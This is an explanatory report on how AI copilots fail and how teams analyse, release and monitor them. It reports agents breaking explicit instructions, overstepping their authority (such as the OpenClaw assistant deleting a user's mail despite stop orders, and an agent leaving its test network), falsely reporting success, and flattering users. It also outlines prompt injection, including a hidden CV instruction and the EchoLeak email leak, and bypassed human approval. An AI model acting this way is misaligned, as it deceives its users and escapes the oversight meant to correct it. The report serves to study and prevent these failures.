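# How AI copilots fail in use, and how teams analyse, release and monitor them

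## What an AI copilot is and what counts as a failure

An AI copilot is an assistant that works inside a tool people already use for their jobs, such as a code editor, an office suite or a clinical record system. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more. Early copilots mostly suggested text or code for the user to accept or reject. Current ones also edit files, run commands and send email. In both cases the user remains responsible for the result, which distinguishes copilots from other products that use the same models.

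### Copilots, public chatbots and unattended agents

Furmakiewicz, Liu and colleagues (2024), writing from Microsoft in *Design and evaluation of AI copilots*, gave an early definition of copilots as assistants that help people carry out cognitive tasks. This definition is too broad for judging reliability because it includes public chatbots, which give outsiders an organisation's answers before any employee has read them. The paper's main example is a shopping assistant for a retailer's customers, who neither work for the retailer nor are responsible for the assistant's advice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite the best-known case involving a public chatbot, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares.

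Copilots are harder to distinguish from "agents", because there is no agreed definition of an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies differ. OpenAI's definition stresses finishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. A more practical test is whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this test to argue that more autonomous systems should be more reliable. A programmer who reads suggested code catches some of the errors in it. In an unattended workflow the output is the final action, so every error takes effect. A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but too unreliable to run unattended.

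*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range between those two cases into five levels, according to whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It puts the copilot metaphor at the lowest level, where the user plans the work and the software helps on request. It also treats autonomy as a design choice, so a developer can require even a very capable model to ask before every step.

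Feng and colleagues gave Microsoft Copilot as their example of the lowest level. A year later, the name covers several levels. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, describes one application in which an employee can ask a question in Chat or hand a whole workflow to Cowork, and in which the software may recommend moving from Chat to Cowork. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, reports that a third part, Autopilot, has its own identity, memory and workspace and keeps working while its user is away. Coding assistants now cover several levels too. *Manage approvals and permissions*, part of the documentation for Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, describes a menu from which a programmer can have the assistant ask before risky actions, let a second model judge each action, or allow everything. The programmer can switch at any time, within limits that the employer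 sets. We can therefore say whether a product is a copilot when it is used for a particular task in a particular mode, but often not whether the product as a whole is one.

### The path of one request

The calculations from here on use an invented company assistant with 5,000 users, who make 50,000 requests a day, an average of ten each. It can read their mail and files, send mail, and delete files. Suppose a user types, "Send the Leeds office the current travel policy and clear out the old versions."

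The user's words go first to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its prompt, manages its memory, runs its tools and displays its output. The harness puts a system prompt before them, in which the developer sets out the assistant's role and limits. It also adds the earlier conversation. Furmakiewicz and colleagues explain that if this conversation has grown too long, the harness either drops the oldest turns or has a model summarise them, and any detail lost in the process never reaches the model again.

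In the next step, retrieval, the harness searches the company's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft calls this grounding in its account of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In that product, the search covers only what the signed-in user already has permission to see. A search for the travel policy might return three versions with nearly identical wording.

The model receives all of this as one long text and produces more text. Its output can include the name of a function, such as "send mail", and the values to fill in, but the model cannot send mail or delete anything itself. The harness decides whether to run the function, runs it, and passes the result back to the model for the next step. Depending on permissions, the harness may run a search at once but hold a deletion until the user confirms it. Microsoft also checks for safety, security and privacy before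 anything appears on screen. The user then reads the draft mail and the list of files to delete, and accepts or refuses.

Each part of this path can change while the others stay as they were, and different organisations control them.

| Part | Who usually controls it | A change that leaves the rest alone |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The copilot's maker, sometimes with additions by the customer | A new sentence asks for shorter answers |
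| Document store | The customer's own staff | Someone uploads a new policy and leaves the old one in place |
| Model | A model developer, through the copilot's maker | The maker switches to a new default model |
| Tools | The maker or another supplier | A mail service renames one of its fields |
| Permissions | The customer's administrators and the user | A team gains access to a shared drive |
| User | The customer | New staff arrive who have never seen the old policy |

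These changes are frequent. On 7 January 2026 Microsoft turned on Anthropic's models by default for most of its commercial Copilot customers, but left them off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association countries. Microsoft has a separate setting for its Office applications in those regions, and the setting's default depends on when the customer's account began. Even a customer who knows every setting may not know which model answered a given question, because, according to Spataro, an "Auto" feature picks the model for each task.

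The harness changes even faster. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Visual Studio Code had moved to weekly stable releases, and listed Autopilot as one of three permission levels. In the editor's documentation, Autopilot is now a separate mode and the levels have different names. Microsoft (2026) groups changes by week in its release notes for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and explains that new features reach some users within a company before others. Two colleagues can therefore be using different versions of the product at the same time.

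### Failure mode, cause, effect and severity

A system with this many parts can fail even when none of them has broken. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing to the machine. Yet the search returned a document that matched the question, the model passed on its content faithfully, and the technician used the tool the employer had supplied. The search and the model could well have passed if each had been tested separately.

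Engineers divide a failure like this into four parts. The *failure mode* is the way the system fails, which here is that the assistant gives an out-of-date procedure as the current one. The *cause* is what made that happen, and there are several possibilities. Someone may have left the old revision in the document store. The search may rank documents by similarity of wording, which barely distinguishes two revisions of the same text. The system prompt may contain no instruction to check revision dates. The *effect* is what happens to people and equipment. In this case, the technician tightens a bolt to the old setting and the machine goes back into service. *Severity* is a grade for how bad that effect is.

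In ordinary speech, people run cause, failure mode and effect together ("the AI hallucinated and we lost a pump"), which makes it harder to choose a repair or judge severity. A repair acts on a cause, so removing the old revision of this one procedure leaves the failure mode in place for every other procedure in the store. Severity belongs to the effect, and one failure mode can have effects of very different severity. Using the old revision hardly matters if the new one changed only the colour of a label, but someone could die if it changed the pressure at which to vent a tank.

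Whether a problem is a failure mode or a cause also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. The team that runs the search engine would call "returns a superseded document" a failure mode, while the team responsible for the whole assistant would call it a cause. For the plant manager, the assistant may be one of several causes of a damaged machine. All three views are valid, but a list that mixes the three boundaries will count one problem three times. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the procedure for listing and ranking such failures, therefore needs a fixed boundary before it starts.

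### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim such as "the assistant is 98% reliable" can be checked only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions in which it should hold, and evidence.

Their definition of failure covers wrong answers and also unacceptable processes, such as a privacy breach, an unauthorised action or an unsafe use of a tool, even when the final answer is right. The example assistant fails, for instance, if it finds the correct travel policy by opening a colleague's confidential folder. An assistant succeeds if it finds that its information is incomplete and declines to answer or passes the question to a person. Under this rule alone, an assistant that declined everything would have a perfect record, so a team has to write down when declining is justified and count unjustified refusals as failures.

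Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the model's reasoning towards it was unsound. This rule is harder to apply because, as they concede, a model's written reasoning may be a plausible story composed after the fact, so sound-looking text does not establish that the process was sound. For most copilots, the rule is workable only for what the harness can record: which documents the assistant opened, which tools it ran and whose permission it had.

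The operating conditions are the users, tasks, data, tools and permissions for which the claim should hold. Pan and colleagues add the hostile conditions that the team expects, such as documents written to mislead the assistant. For the example assistant, a usable claim might be that in at least 99.5% of requests from head-office staff for a company policy in English, it gives the version in force or reports that it cannot find one. This claim does not cover deleting files or answering questions from staff in Leeds about local rules.

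The evidence comes from tests before release and records of use afterwards, and it goes out of date when the system changes. Pan and colleagues hold that whenever a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow changes, the team must document the change and retest the parts it affects, because the earlier results came from a different system. Revising a document can also make test results out of date. Suppose the maintenance assistant passes its tests on Monday and an engineer revises a procedure on Tuesday. If the document store still returns the old text, an answer that passed on Monday is now wrong, even though the software hasn't changed.

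Applied strictly, this rule would leave a team whose copilot is updated weekly with no usable evidence more than about a week old. Retesting only "affected parts" makes the rule workable, but someone must judge which parts those are, and Furmakiewicz and colleagues warn that even a small rewording of a system prompt can greatly alter a copilot's behaviour. Pan and colleagues also do not measure how quickly evidence becomes outdated. Their argument rests on established engineering practice, and it supports recording versions and frequently repeating low-effort tests more strongly than any particular retesting interval.

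### Counting failures and weighing them

A failure count means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use it covers. Pan and colleagues counted each time a self-driving car left autonomous mode during tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars had driven much farther. Waymo's rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's rate of 0.593.

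A copilot's failure rate depends on whether you count per request or per action. Suppose 500 of the example assistant's 50,000 daily requests involve deleting a file, and one of those deletions is wrong. That is one wrong deletion per 50,000 requests, which makes the risk look small, or one per 500 deletions. The rate per deletion is the better guide to whether the assistant should be allowed to delete files.

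Average accuracy, the share of tasks a system gets right, does not show whether failures are predictable. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, take its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 1 when every task either always succeeds or always fails. An assistant that always succeeds on four of five equally common kinds of request and always fails on the fifth is 80% accurate and scores 1, and its users can learn to avoid the fifth kind. An assistant with an 80% chance of success on every request is just as accurate but scores 0.36, and its users have to check everything because they cannot learn which requests will fail. Across 15 models, the researchers found that this consistency had improved far less than accuracy. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the gap may have changed since.

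Accuracy also leaves out how severe each failure is. Suppose the example assistant has two versions. Version A fails on 2% of requests, and each failure wastes three minutes of its user's time. Version B has these minor failures on only 1% of requests, but on one request in 100,000 it also deletes a folder that somebody needed. B is more accurate by almost a percentage point. Compared with A, it prevents 500 minor failures a day, which saves 25 hours of work, but it deletes a needed folder every two days on average, or about 180 a year. B is better only if losing a folder wastes less than 50 hours of work on average, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

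Even that average may be misleading, because most of the folders will be easy to restore, but one may hold the only copy of a contract. Pan and colleagues call this pattern heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a reason in itself to block a release. Ordinary testing will seldom reveal such failures. A trial of version B on 1,000 typical requests would have a 99% chance of containing no wrongful deletions.

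## The ways copilots fail

A team needs categories to guide its search for the ways a copilot can fail. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels by where they arise. At the component level, a single part, such as the model, the search or a piece of software, gives a bad result. At the operating-loop level, the parts work but the cycle of reading, deciding and acting goes wrong. The conduct level covers actions that the user or employer didn't authorise. The network and governance level covers failures between several AI agents or among the people who supervise them. These levels suit copilots because a different group of people can usually fix the failures at each level.

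| Level | Question to ask | Example from the invented company assistant | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Did one part give a wrong result? | It states a hotel allowance that no policy contains | The answer has no source, or the source contradicts it |
| Operating loop | Did the system remember, check and stop when it should? | Late in a long session, it no longer asks before deleting | It repeats steps or breaks an instruction it followed earlier |
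| Conduct | Did its actions stay within what the user authorised? | A user asks which files are out of date, and it deletes them | The log contains an action that no request covers |
| Network and governance | Did a handoff or a gap in supervision cause the harm? | A second agent receives "clear the policy folder" instead of "delete the old versions" | The last instruction in the chain differs from the user's |

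One incident can involve failures at several levels. Pan and colleagues describe security tests in which an AI agent found a way out of its test network. They place the open route at the component level and the agent's decision to continue past the boundary at the loop level. The agent's effects on real systems were a failure of conduct, and the weak supervision of the test was a failure of governance.

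### Failures of a component

A language model writes text that is likely to follow what came before, and likely text can be false. When a copilot states something that its sources do not support, people usually call it a hallucination. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, argues that hallucinations are especially dangerous inside a larger system, because the next program receives the invented content without an error signal and builds on it. A missing citation is a warning sign, but an answer with citations can still be wrong. Pan and colleagues mention a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that cited nonexistent works and contained an invented court quotation. Someone therefore has to open the source and compare it with the answer.

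Even that check would miss an out-of-date document, such as the superseded maintenance procedure in the previous section. The document's revision date is a better sign, as is a wrong answer to a fixed test question that the copilot used to get right. The search can also return a current document that applies to someone else. For instance, the example assistant may answer a question from Leeds by quoting the head-office rule accurately, even though that rule doesn't apply to Leeds.

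The harness has bugs like any other software. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) collected more than 3,800 problem reports from the public issue trackers of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, coding assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The study classifies symptoms separately from root causes, which matters because users see only the symptom. If a harness cuts off the end of a long file before the model reads it, the answer will look like a model error, and the team may waste days rewording the prompt. An engineer can find harness faults by comparing the user's input with what the harness sent to the model, and the model's output with what appeared on screen.

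Components also change when a supplier updates the model. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a prompt as a specification of behaviour, which a new model may interpret differently. A question in a company system may pass through five prompts: one checks it for safety, one classifies it, one rewrites it as a search query, one drafts the answer and one formats it. An update can disrupt any of these, and the user sees only the combined result.

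*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual comparison of several Anthropic models. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt required Python, and another wrapped its output in data the prompt had not requested. Customers can expect such differences when they choose to change models. But database code from one model, Claude Sonnet 4, passed every test one day and failed a security-related test the next. The paper suggests that the supplier had silently changed something. One failure is weak evidence of that, since a model can answer the same prompt differently by chance. A silent change would leave other signs too. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists sudden shifts in a product's measurements when the team has changed nothing, user complaints that the system behaves differently, and errors in programs that read the model's output.

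### Failures of the operating loop

Compaction is the summarising of a long conversation when it nears the limit of the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. How much this matters depends on which details the summary leaves out.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that compaction, which summarises an agent's earlier context, drops rules more often than goals. They ran coding agents on long tasks, including one whose opening message contained three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In records of real coding sessions, compaction was about six times as likely to drop an instruction about how to work or what to leave alone as a description of what to build.

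Yet compacting earlier and more often hardly changed task scores for the two models with the largest context windows among those whose results Salle and colleagues could compare. They explain that an agent can recover its goal and progress by re-reading the files it has written, whereas a rule the user typed may exist only in the conversation. A test that scores only the finished work will therefore miss the loss of such a rule. The models they tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones may keep more of the rules.

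A copilot can lose constraints when it summarises a long conversation, and short trial sessions can miss this too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserted constraints into conversations of different lengths and checked whether they survived summarising. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and the share fell as the length grew towards 100,000. The researchers also examined 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests, and no summarising method they tested kept more than 28.6% of them.

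An agent is unlikely to notice what a summary of its earlier work left out because, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out, it has little reason to look for something it does not know is missing. The summary also restates that work in a different voice, so a tentative plan may read as a settled one. The clearest sign for the user is a change in behaviour partway through a long session. For instance, a copilot that has asked before every deletion may stop asking.

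Some wrong tool choices are easier to see than others. Vinay describes models that call a nonexistent function or supply invalid values, because a plausible-looking call is as easy to generate as a correct one. The harness or the tool then returns an error. But no error appears if the example assistant deletes a file it should have archived, because both tools are valid. Vinay also notes that engineers misdiagnose such failures. They investigate the outside tool when the model made a bad call, and they blame the model when the tool's supplier has changed a data format.

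An agent can also get stuck, repeating a step or retrying a failed one without limit. Because it never reports a failure, the user may see only a timeout. Pan and colleagues recommend watching for sudden increases in tool errors and for tasks that take more steps than usual.

Operational errors, such as malformed commands and wrong paths, may be a small part of what annoys users. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions with coding assistants and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer corrected or objected to what the assistant had done. Only 2.9% of these episodes included operational errors. Among those that the log showed were resolved, the assistant had resolved about a fifth by itself. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the immediate error messages.

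### Failures of conduct

In the same sessions, the most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the assistant had broken an explicit instruction. In one episode, a programmer asked for a minimal change to allow one database column to be empty, and the assistant expanded it into a full database migration. A further 10% involved actions that went beyond the request but broke no stated rule. Assistants changed code when they were only asked a question about it, or added unrequested infrastructure during a narrow task. An episode could have more than one label, and in 39% of those with excess actions, the assistant also misread what the programmer wanted.

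These failures show up when someone compares the log of actions with the request. In 90.5% of episodes, the failure only wasted the programmer's effort or reduced their trust, and just 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the assistant crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. Tang and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the assistants are safe, because programmers were watching and corrected them.

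False reports of success appeared in 23% of episodes. The assistant said that a feature worked or that tests had passed, but the programmer's next message showed otherwise. Comparing the assistant's claim with the test record or the files usually shows whether it is true. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of episodes fell, but violations of instructions and false reports made up a growing share of them. As an untested explanation, Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and answers that sound complete because these are easier to measure than obedience to constraints or honest progress reports.

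Flattery has a related origin. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often rate agreement and praise highly, so a model can learn to flatter. Flattery can increase suddenly, as it did with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. In a copilot, it may look like ordinary helpfulness. For example, a manager asks the example assistant to check "this solid budget", and it praises the budget but doesn't mention an error in the total. A team can detect this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion and comparing the answers. It can't rely on complaints, because few people object to praise. Tang and colleagues' method would therefore miss most flattery, since it finds only failures that programmers objected to.

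It is debatable whether flattery belongs at the conduct level, since it is caused by a component, the trained model. Pan and colleagues treat honesty as a matter of conduct, and flattery is better placed there in this report too, because the user experiences a dishonest answer whatever produced it.

### Failures of the network and of governance

Some copilots divide a job among several agents, and each handoff usually shortens the instructions. A handoff can easily drop the word "old" from "delete the old versions", and the next agent may then delete the current one too. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which longer chains of delegation led to more breaches of authority in some hierarchies, even though the agents completed more of their tasks. A team that tracks only completed tasks would see an improvement. To find the fault, it has to compare the instruction at each handoff with the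 user's original words.

Using one model to check another may add less safety than it seems to. Suppose two models each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in a hundred gets past both, but if they always miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. This risk applies to any product that lets a second model approve the first one's actions, as Visual Studio Code does. If the checker almost never disagrees, that is a reason to suspect it is missing the same mistakes, although the first model may just make few of them.

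Governance failures involve people's decisions about the copilot. An administrator might give the example assistant access to a new shared drive without telling the team that tested it. Vinay adds the case of a company that saves money by shortening the text it sends to the model or by switching to a weaker model. The answers get worse without setting off an alert, and users are the first to notice. Often a governance failure first becomes visible when something has gone wrong and nobody can establish who approved the change.

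### Prompt injection

Prompt injection can cause failures at several levels at once. It occurs when a copilot follows instructions hidden in content it reads, such as a web page or an email, as if its user had given them. For example, a CV might contain an instruction in invisible text for a recruiter's copilot to approve the candidate.

The example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database can't treat the data as a command.

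A language model has no such separation, because the system prompt, the user's request and the retrieved email reach it as one text. Developers label the parts and train models to give some labels priority over others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers labels and separators useful practice but finds that they don't create a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives one reason. In its experiments, the models inferred who was speaking mainly from the style of a passage, even when its label indicated a different source.

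Training can make a model less likely to obey text in an email, but this is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats it. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

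Anyone who can email an employee can therefore put text in front of the example assistant's model, which can send mail and delete files. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. A typical sign of such an attack is an action unrelated to the user's request, soon after the copilot has read something from outside. David C adds that attackers usually need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may indicate an attack in progress.

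### Microsoft's two editions

Pan and colleagues' levels are broad, and a security team will want more specific categories. Microsoft has published the best-known set for AI agents. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, April 2025) lists 27 failure modes and was written for the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. It separates safety failures, which harm users or society, from security failures, in which a system loses its confidentiality, availability or integrity. It also separates failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make worse.

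| Group | What the modes name |
|---|---|
| New, safety (4) | Harmful content passing between agents; unequal service to users who share an agent; loss of an organisation's own knowledge; priorities that put a user's safety at risk |
| New, security (6) | Takeover of an agent; insertion of a hostile agent; impersonation of an agent; changes to the order in which agents work; tampering with the creation of new agents; evasion of safety rules through several agents |
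| Older, safety (7) | Too little transparency and accountability; users' emotional attachment; amplified bias; impersonation of a user; information too unclear for real consent; hallucination; misread instructions |
| Older, security (10) | Corrupted or stolen memory; a corrupted knowledge base; prompt injection through outside content; bypassed human approval; compromised or malicious tools; incorrect permissions; exhausted resources; poor isolation; too much freedom to act; lost records of where data came from |

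Some of these, such as incorrect permissions and poor isolation, are causes rather than failure modes in the sense used here, because an agent with incorrect permissions has not yet done anything wrong. The list also has no entry for flattery or for a supplier's update. Bryan and colleagues included failures that agents inherit from their models only where working as an agent adds something to them, and they state that the list is not exhaustive. A copilot team that used only this list would miss several everyday failures described above.

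In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* added seven categories, all of them concerned with attacks.

| Added category | What it names |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin or a tool's description, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour |
| Goal hijacking | Hostile instructions that resemble part of the task redirect the agent's final goal, without a full takeover |
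| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another agent accepts the claim unchecked |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for an agent that works through the screen |
| Session context contamination | Material placed early in a session biases later steps, although no single step looks wrong |
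| MCP and plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust built into the standards that connect models to tools, chiefly the Model Context Protocol |
| Capability and architecture disclosure | The agent reveals how it works, such as the names of its tools or the conditions under which it asks for approval |

Several of these overlap. For example, a tool description with hidden instructions is both supply chain compromise and plugin abuse. Most of the seven involve hostile content that changes what the model does, whether it arrives through a plugin, a picture, another agent or an earlier message. The list is useful for deciding where to test, but a team that used it as a list of repairs would be fixing one weakness under several names.

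### How the lists were made, and what they can say about frequency

Microsoft's second edition describes the first edition as largely a forecast, based on interviews with practitioners, threat modelling and some early experience. In threat modelling, a team examines a system's design to work out how someone could attack it. Microsoft's announcement of the first edition also mentions internal red teaming, so that edition was not purely a forecast. Interviews and threat modelling can show that a failure is possible and plausible, but not how often it happens.

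The second edition draws on twelve months of red-team attacks on deployed systems. The team exploited the bypass of human approval most consistently, at "very high frequency", and saw prompt injection and corrupted memory at "high frequency". All three were already in the first edition, which is some evidence for its forecasts. But Microsoft doesn't report how many attempts the team made or how many systems it attacked. Even with those numbers, the frequencies would measure how often skilled attackers succeed against systems they choose. An ordinary user's chance of meeting the same failure could be far lower, and it also depends on how many attackers are trying.

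Vinay built a list of fifteen modes from published research. It has three groups:

- Reasoning failures are hallucination, self-contradiction, plans that collapse or loop, overconfidence, and failure to follow the task's constraints.
- Input and context failures are ambiguous prompts, prompt injection, lost context, unfamiliar subject matter, and conflicting instructions.
- System and operational failures are bad tool calls, breakdowns of outside tools, failed communication between agents, output that breaks business rules, and quality lost to cost-cutting.

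The paper's summary also includes "version drift", the change in behaviour after a supplier's update, among the fifteen modes, but the list omits it and a later part of the paper covers it. The omission makes sense if we treat an update as a cause, since it can produce almost any mode on the list. Like other reviews, Vinay's shows what researchers have studied, but the frequencies it quotes are from other people's experiments, whose conditions may not resemble those of a working copilot.

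Public incidents seem a better basis for counting. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classifies 499 incidents from two public databases under 14 failure modes, allowing more than one per incident. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents. Problems with collecting and processing training data accounted for 86, undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI for 80, and hallucination for 56.

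Hallucination was the most frequent mode among harms to people who were using the AI system themselves, which makes it more relevant to copilots than malicious use. The malicious incidents were largely deepfakes (faked images, recordings or videos of people), which have little to do with a company's mail assistant, so they do not show that malicious use is a copilot's most likely failure. Li and colleagues warn that sensational events probably get too much coverage, while people may conceal unauthorised use of AI at work. They assumed the worst case where a report did not establish whether harm had occurred. The counts cannot be converted into rates because nobody knows how many uses of AI produced the 499 incidents.

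One event can belong under two headings. When lawyers presented invented cases in court, Li and colleagues recorded both a hallucination and improper use, because the model had made up the cases and the lawyer had not checked them, and the harm would not have occurred without both failures.

Tang and colleagues' session logs come closest to giving a failure rate, because they include sessions where nothing went wrong. They found about one episode for every eight user messages in code editors and one for every twenty in command-line tools. These figures count only failures that the user objected to, and the logs come only from programmers who had made them public. A model labelled the episodes. It agreed with the experts' final label in 84% of cases on the form of the failure but in only 64% on the severity of the damage, so the shares for each kind of failure are more trustworthy than those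 for severity. The logs did not show the cause of 27% of episodes.

No single source would have given *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) a complete list of faults. It first listed faults from the histories of software projects and from developers' conversations with AI, then interviewed developers. The interviews added 11 types of fault that the written records had missed, but the interviewees mentioned only 46 of the 76 most specific types found in the records. A copilot team can use published lists to decide what to look for and should also interview its own users, but it needs its own logs to measure how often each failure occurs in its product.

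### One deletion under two schemes

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, connected an open-source assistant called OpenClaw to her inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting mail anyway. The programmer Simon Willison quotes her explanation that the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the assistant "lost my original instruction". He also describes her screenshots, which show the assistant continuing after she ordered it several times to stop.

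Fortune (2026) and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also covered the event, but both rely on Yue's own account. Yue did not claim to know the whole cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed the instructions she could find telling the assistant to be proactive, and she wondered whether she had missed one.

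The event needs at least three entries under Pan and colleagues' levels. Losing the instruction was a loop failure, which the makers of the harness can repair by storing users' constraints outside the summary. Continuing after an order to stop was also a loop failure, but it needs a different repair, such as a stop button that halts the harness without relying on the model to read another message. Deleting mail without approval was a failure of conduct. Whoever controls the assistant's permissions can address that by having the harness block every deletion until the user confirms it.

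Microsoft's scheme classifies the event differently. "Human-in-the-loop bypass" describes what happened to Yue's right of approval, but it is a security category that suggests an attacker, and there was none. "Session context contamination" also requires an attacker. "Misinterpretation of instructions" is a safety category, but if Yue's explanation is right, the instruction had disappeared before the assistant could misread it. The best fit is "excessive agency", which leads to the same fix as the conduct entry. None of the categories points clearly to the lost instruction. A team that chose misinterpretation might reword the instruction more forcefully, and the next summary could drop that version too.

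Experiments by Wang and colleagues help to show how much each repair would achieve. They gave an agent a similar inbox and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted mail without approval afterwards. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) ended in an unapproved deletion, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) in which the summary kept it. In a separate trial, they repeated the instruction right after compaction, and 13 of 100 sessions still ended in unapproved deletions.

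The experiment used only one model, the openly available gpt-oss-120b, so these percentages may not hold for others. Still, they suggest that better memory would prevent many of the deletions but leave too many for a real inbox. A confirmation step in the harness would stop the rest, but it wouldn't help with instructions that have no such step, such as a request to keep a client's name out of a report. A team that files the incident under one heading will probably assign one of these repairs and forget the other, so it should record each failure separately and assign each an owner.

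## Why people miss a copilot's errors

A confirmation step prevents a wrongful deletion only if the person confirming it notices that something is wrong. Many organisations rely on people to catch errors in this way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. The number of errors that get through therefore depends on both how often the copilot errs and how often its users notice.

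Suppose the example assistant errs in 1% of its 50,000 daily requests and users catch 80% of the errors. It makes 500 errors a day, and 100 get through. The company then switches to a better model that errs in only 0.5% of requests. Users see fewer errors, check less, and catch only 60%. The assistant makes 250 errors a day, and 100 still get through. If users caught only half, 125 would get through, more than before the switch.

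These catch rates are invented, but research on people who supervise machines gives reason to expect a similar fall in practice. Testing the model alone would not show this fall. Users' ratings wouldn't show it either, because people don't complain about errors they haven't noticed.

### Automation bias and rare errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it as one otherwise would. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of resulting error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for instance by sending the Leeds office an old travel policy because the assistant attached it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine failed to flag. A user who asks the assistant to list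 the risks in a contract may never notice a risk it left out, since nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Even a user who distrusts the assistant can miss errors, because attention fades. People watching for a rare signal detect it less often as it becomes rarer and as the watch gets longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this pattern as well documented. Training doesn't remove the problem. A 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, which *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites, reported that newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

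A copilot's worst errors can be far rarer than any error a laboratory would test. In the earlier example, the assistant handled 500 deletions a day for 5,000 users, and one of the 500 was wrong each day. The average user would confirm a deletion every ten working days and meet a wrong one about once in 20 years. At that rate, users can't learn from experience what such an error looks like.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise a coding agent. The study gave 36 people programming tasks in which the agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed its checks, or code that passed its checks despite a silent defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of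 it. Participants' programming experience varied, so professional teams may do better.

Recent experience seems to matter too. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they examined a system's work at first but became "mindless" once it was clearly doing a good job. Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist, but it was unclear from the interviews whether such care lasts. These are only a few people's recollections, but they are consistent with the assumption in the calculation above that people check less after an AI succeeds.

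### When professionals receive wrong advice

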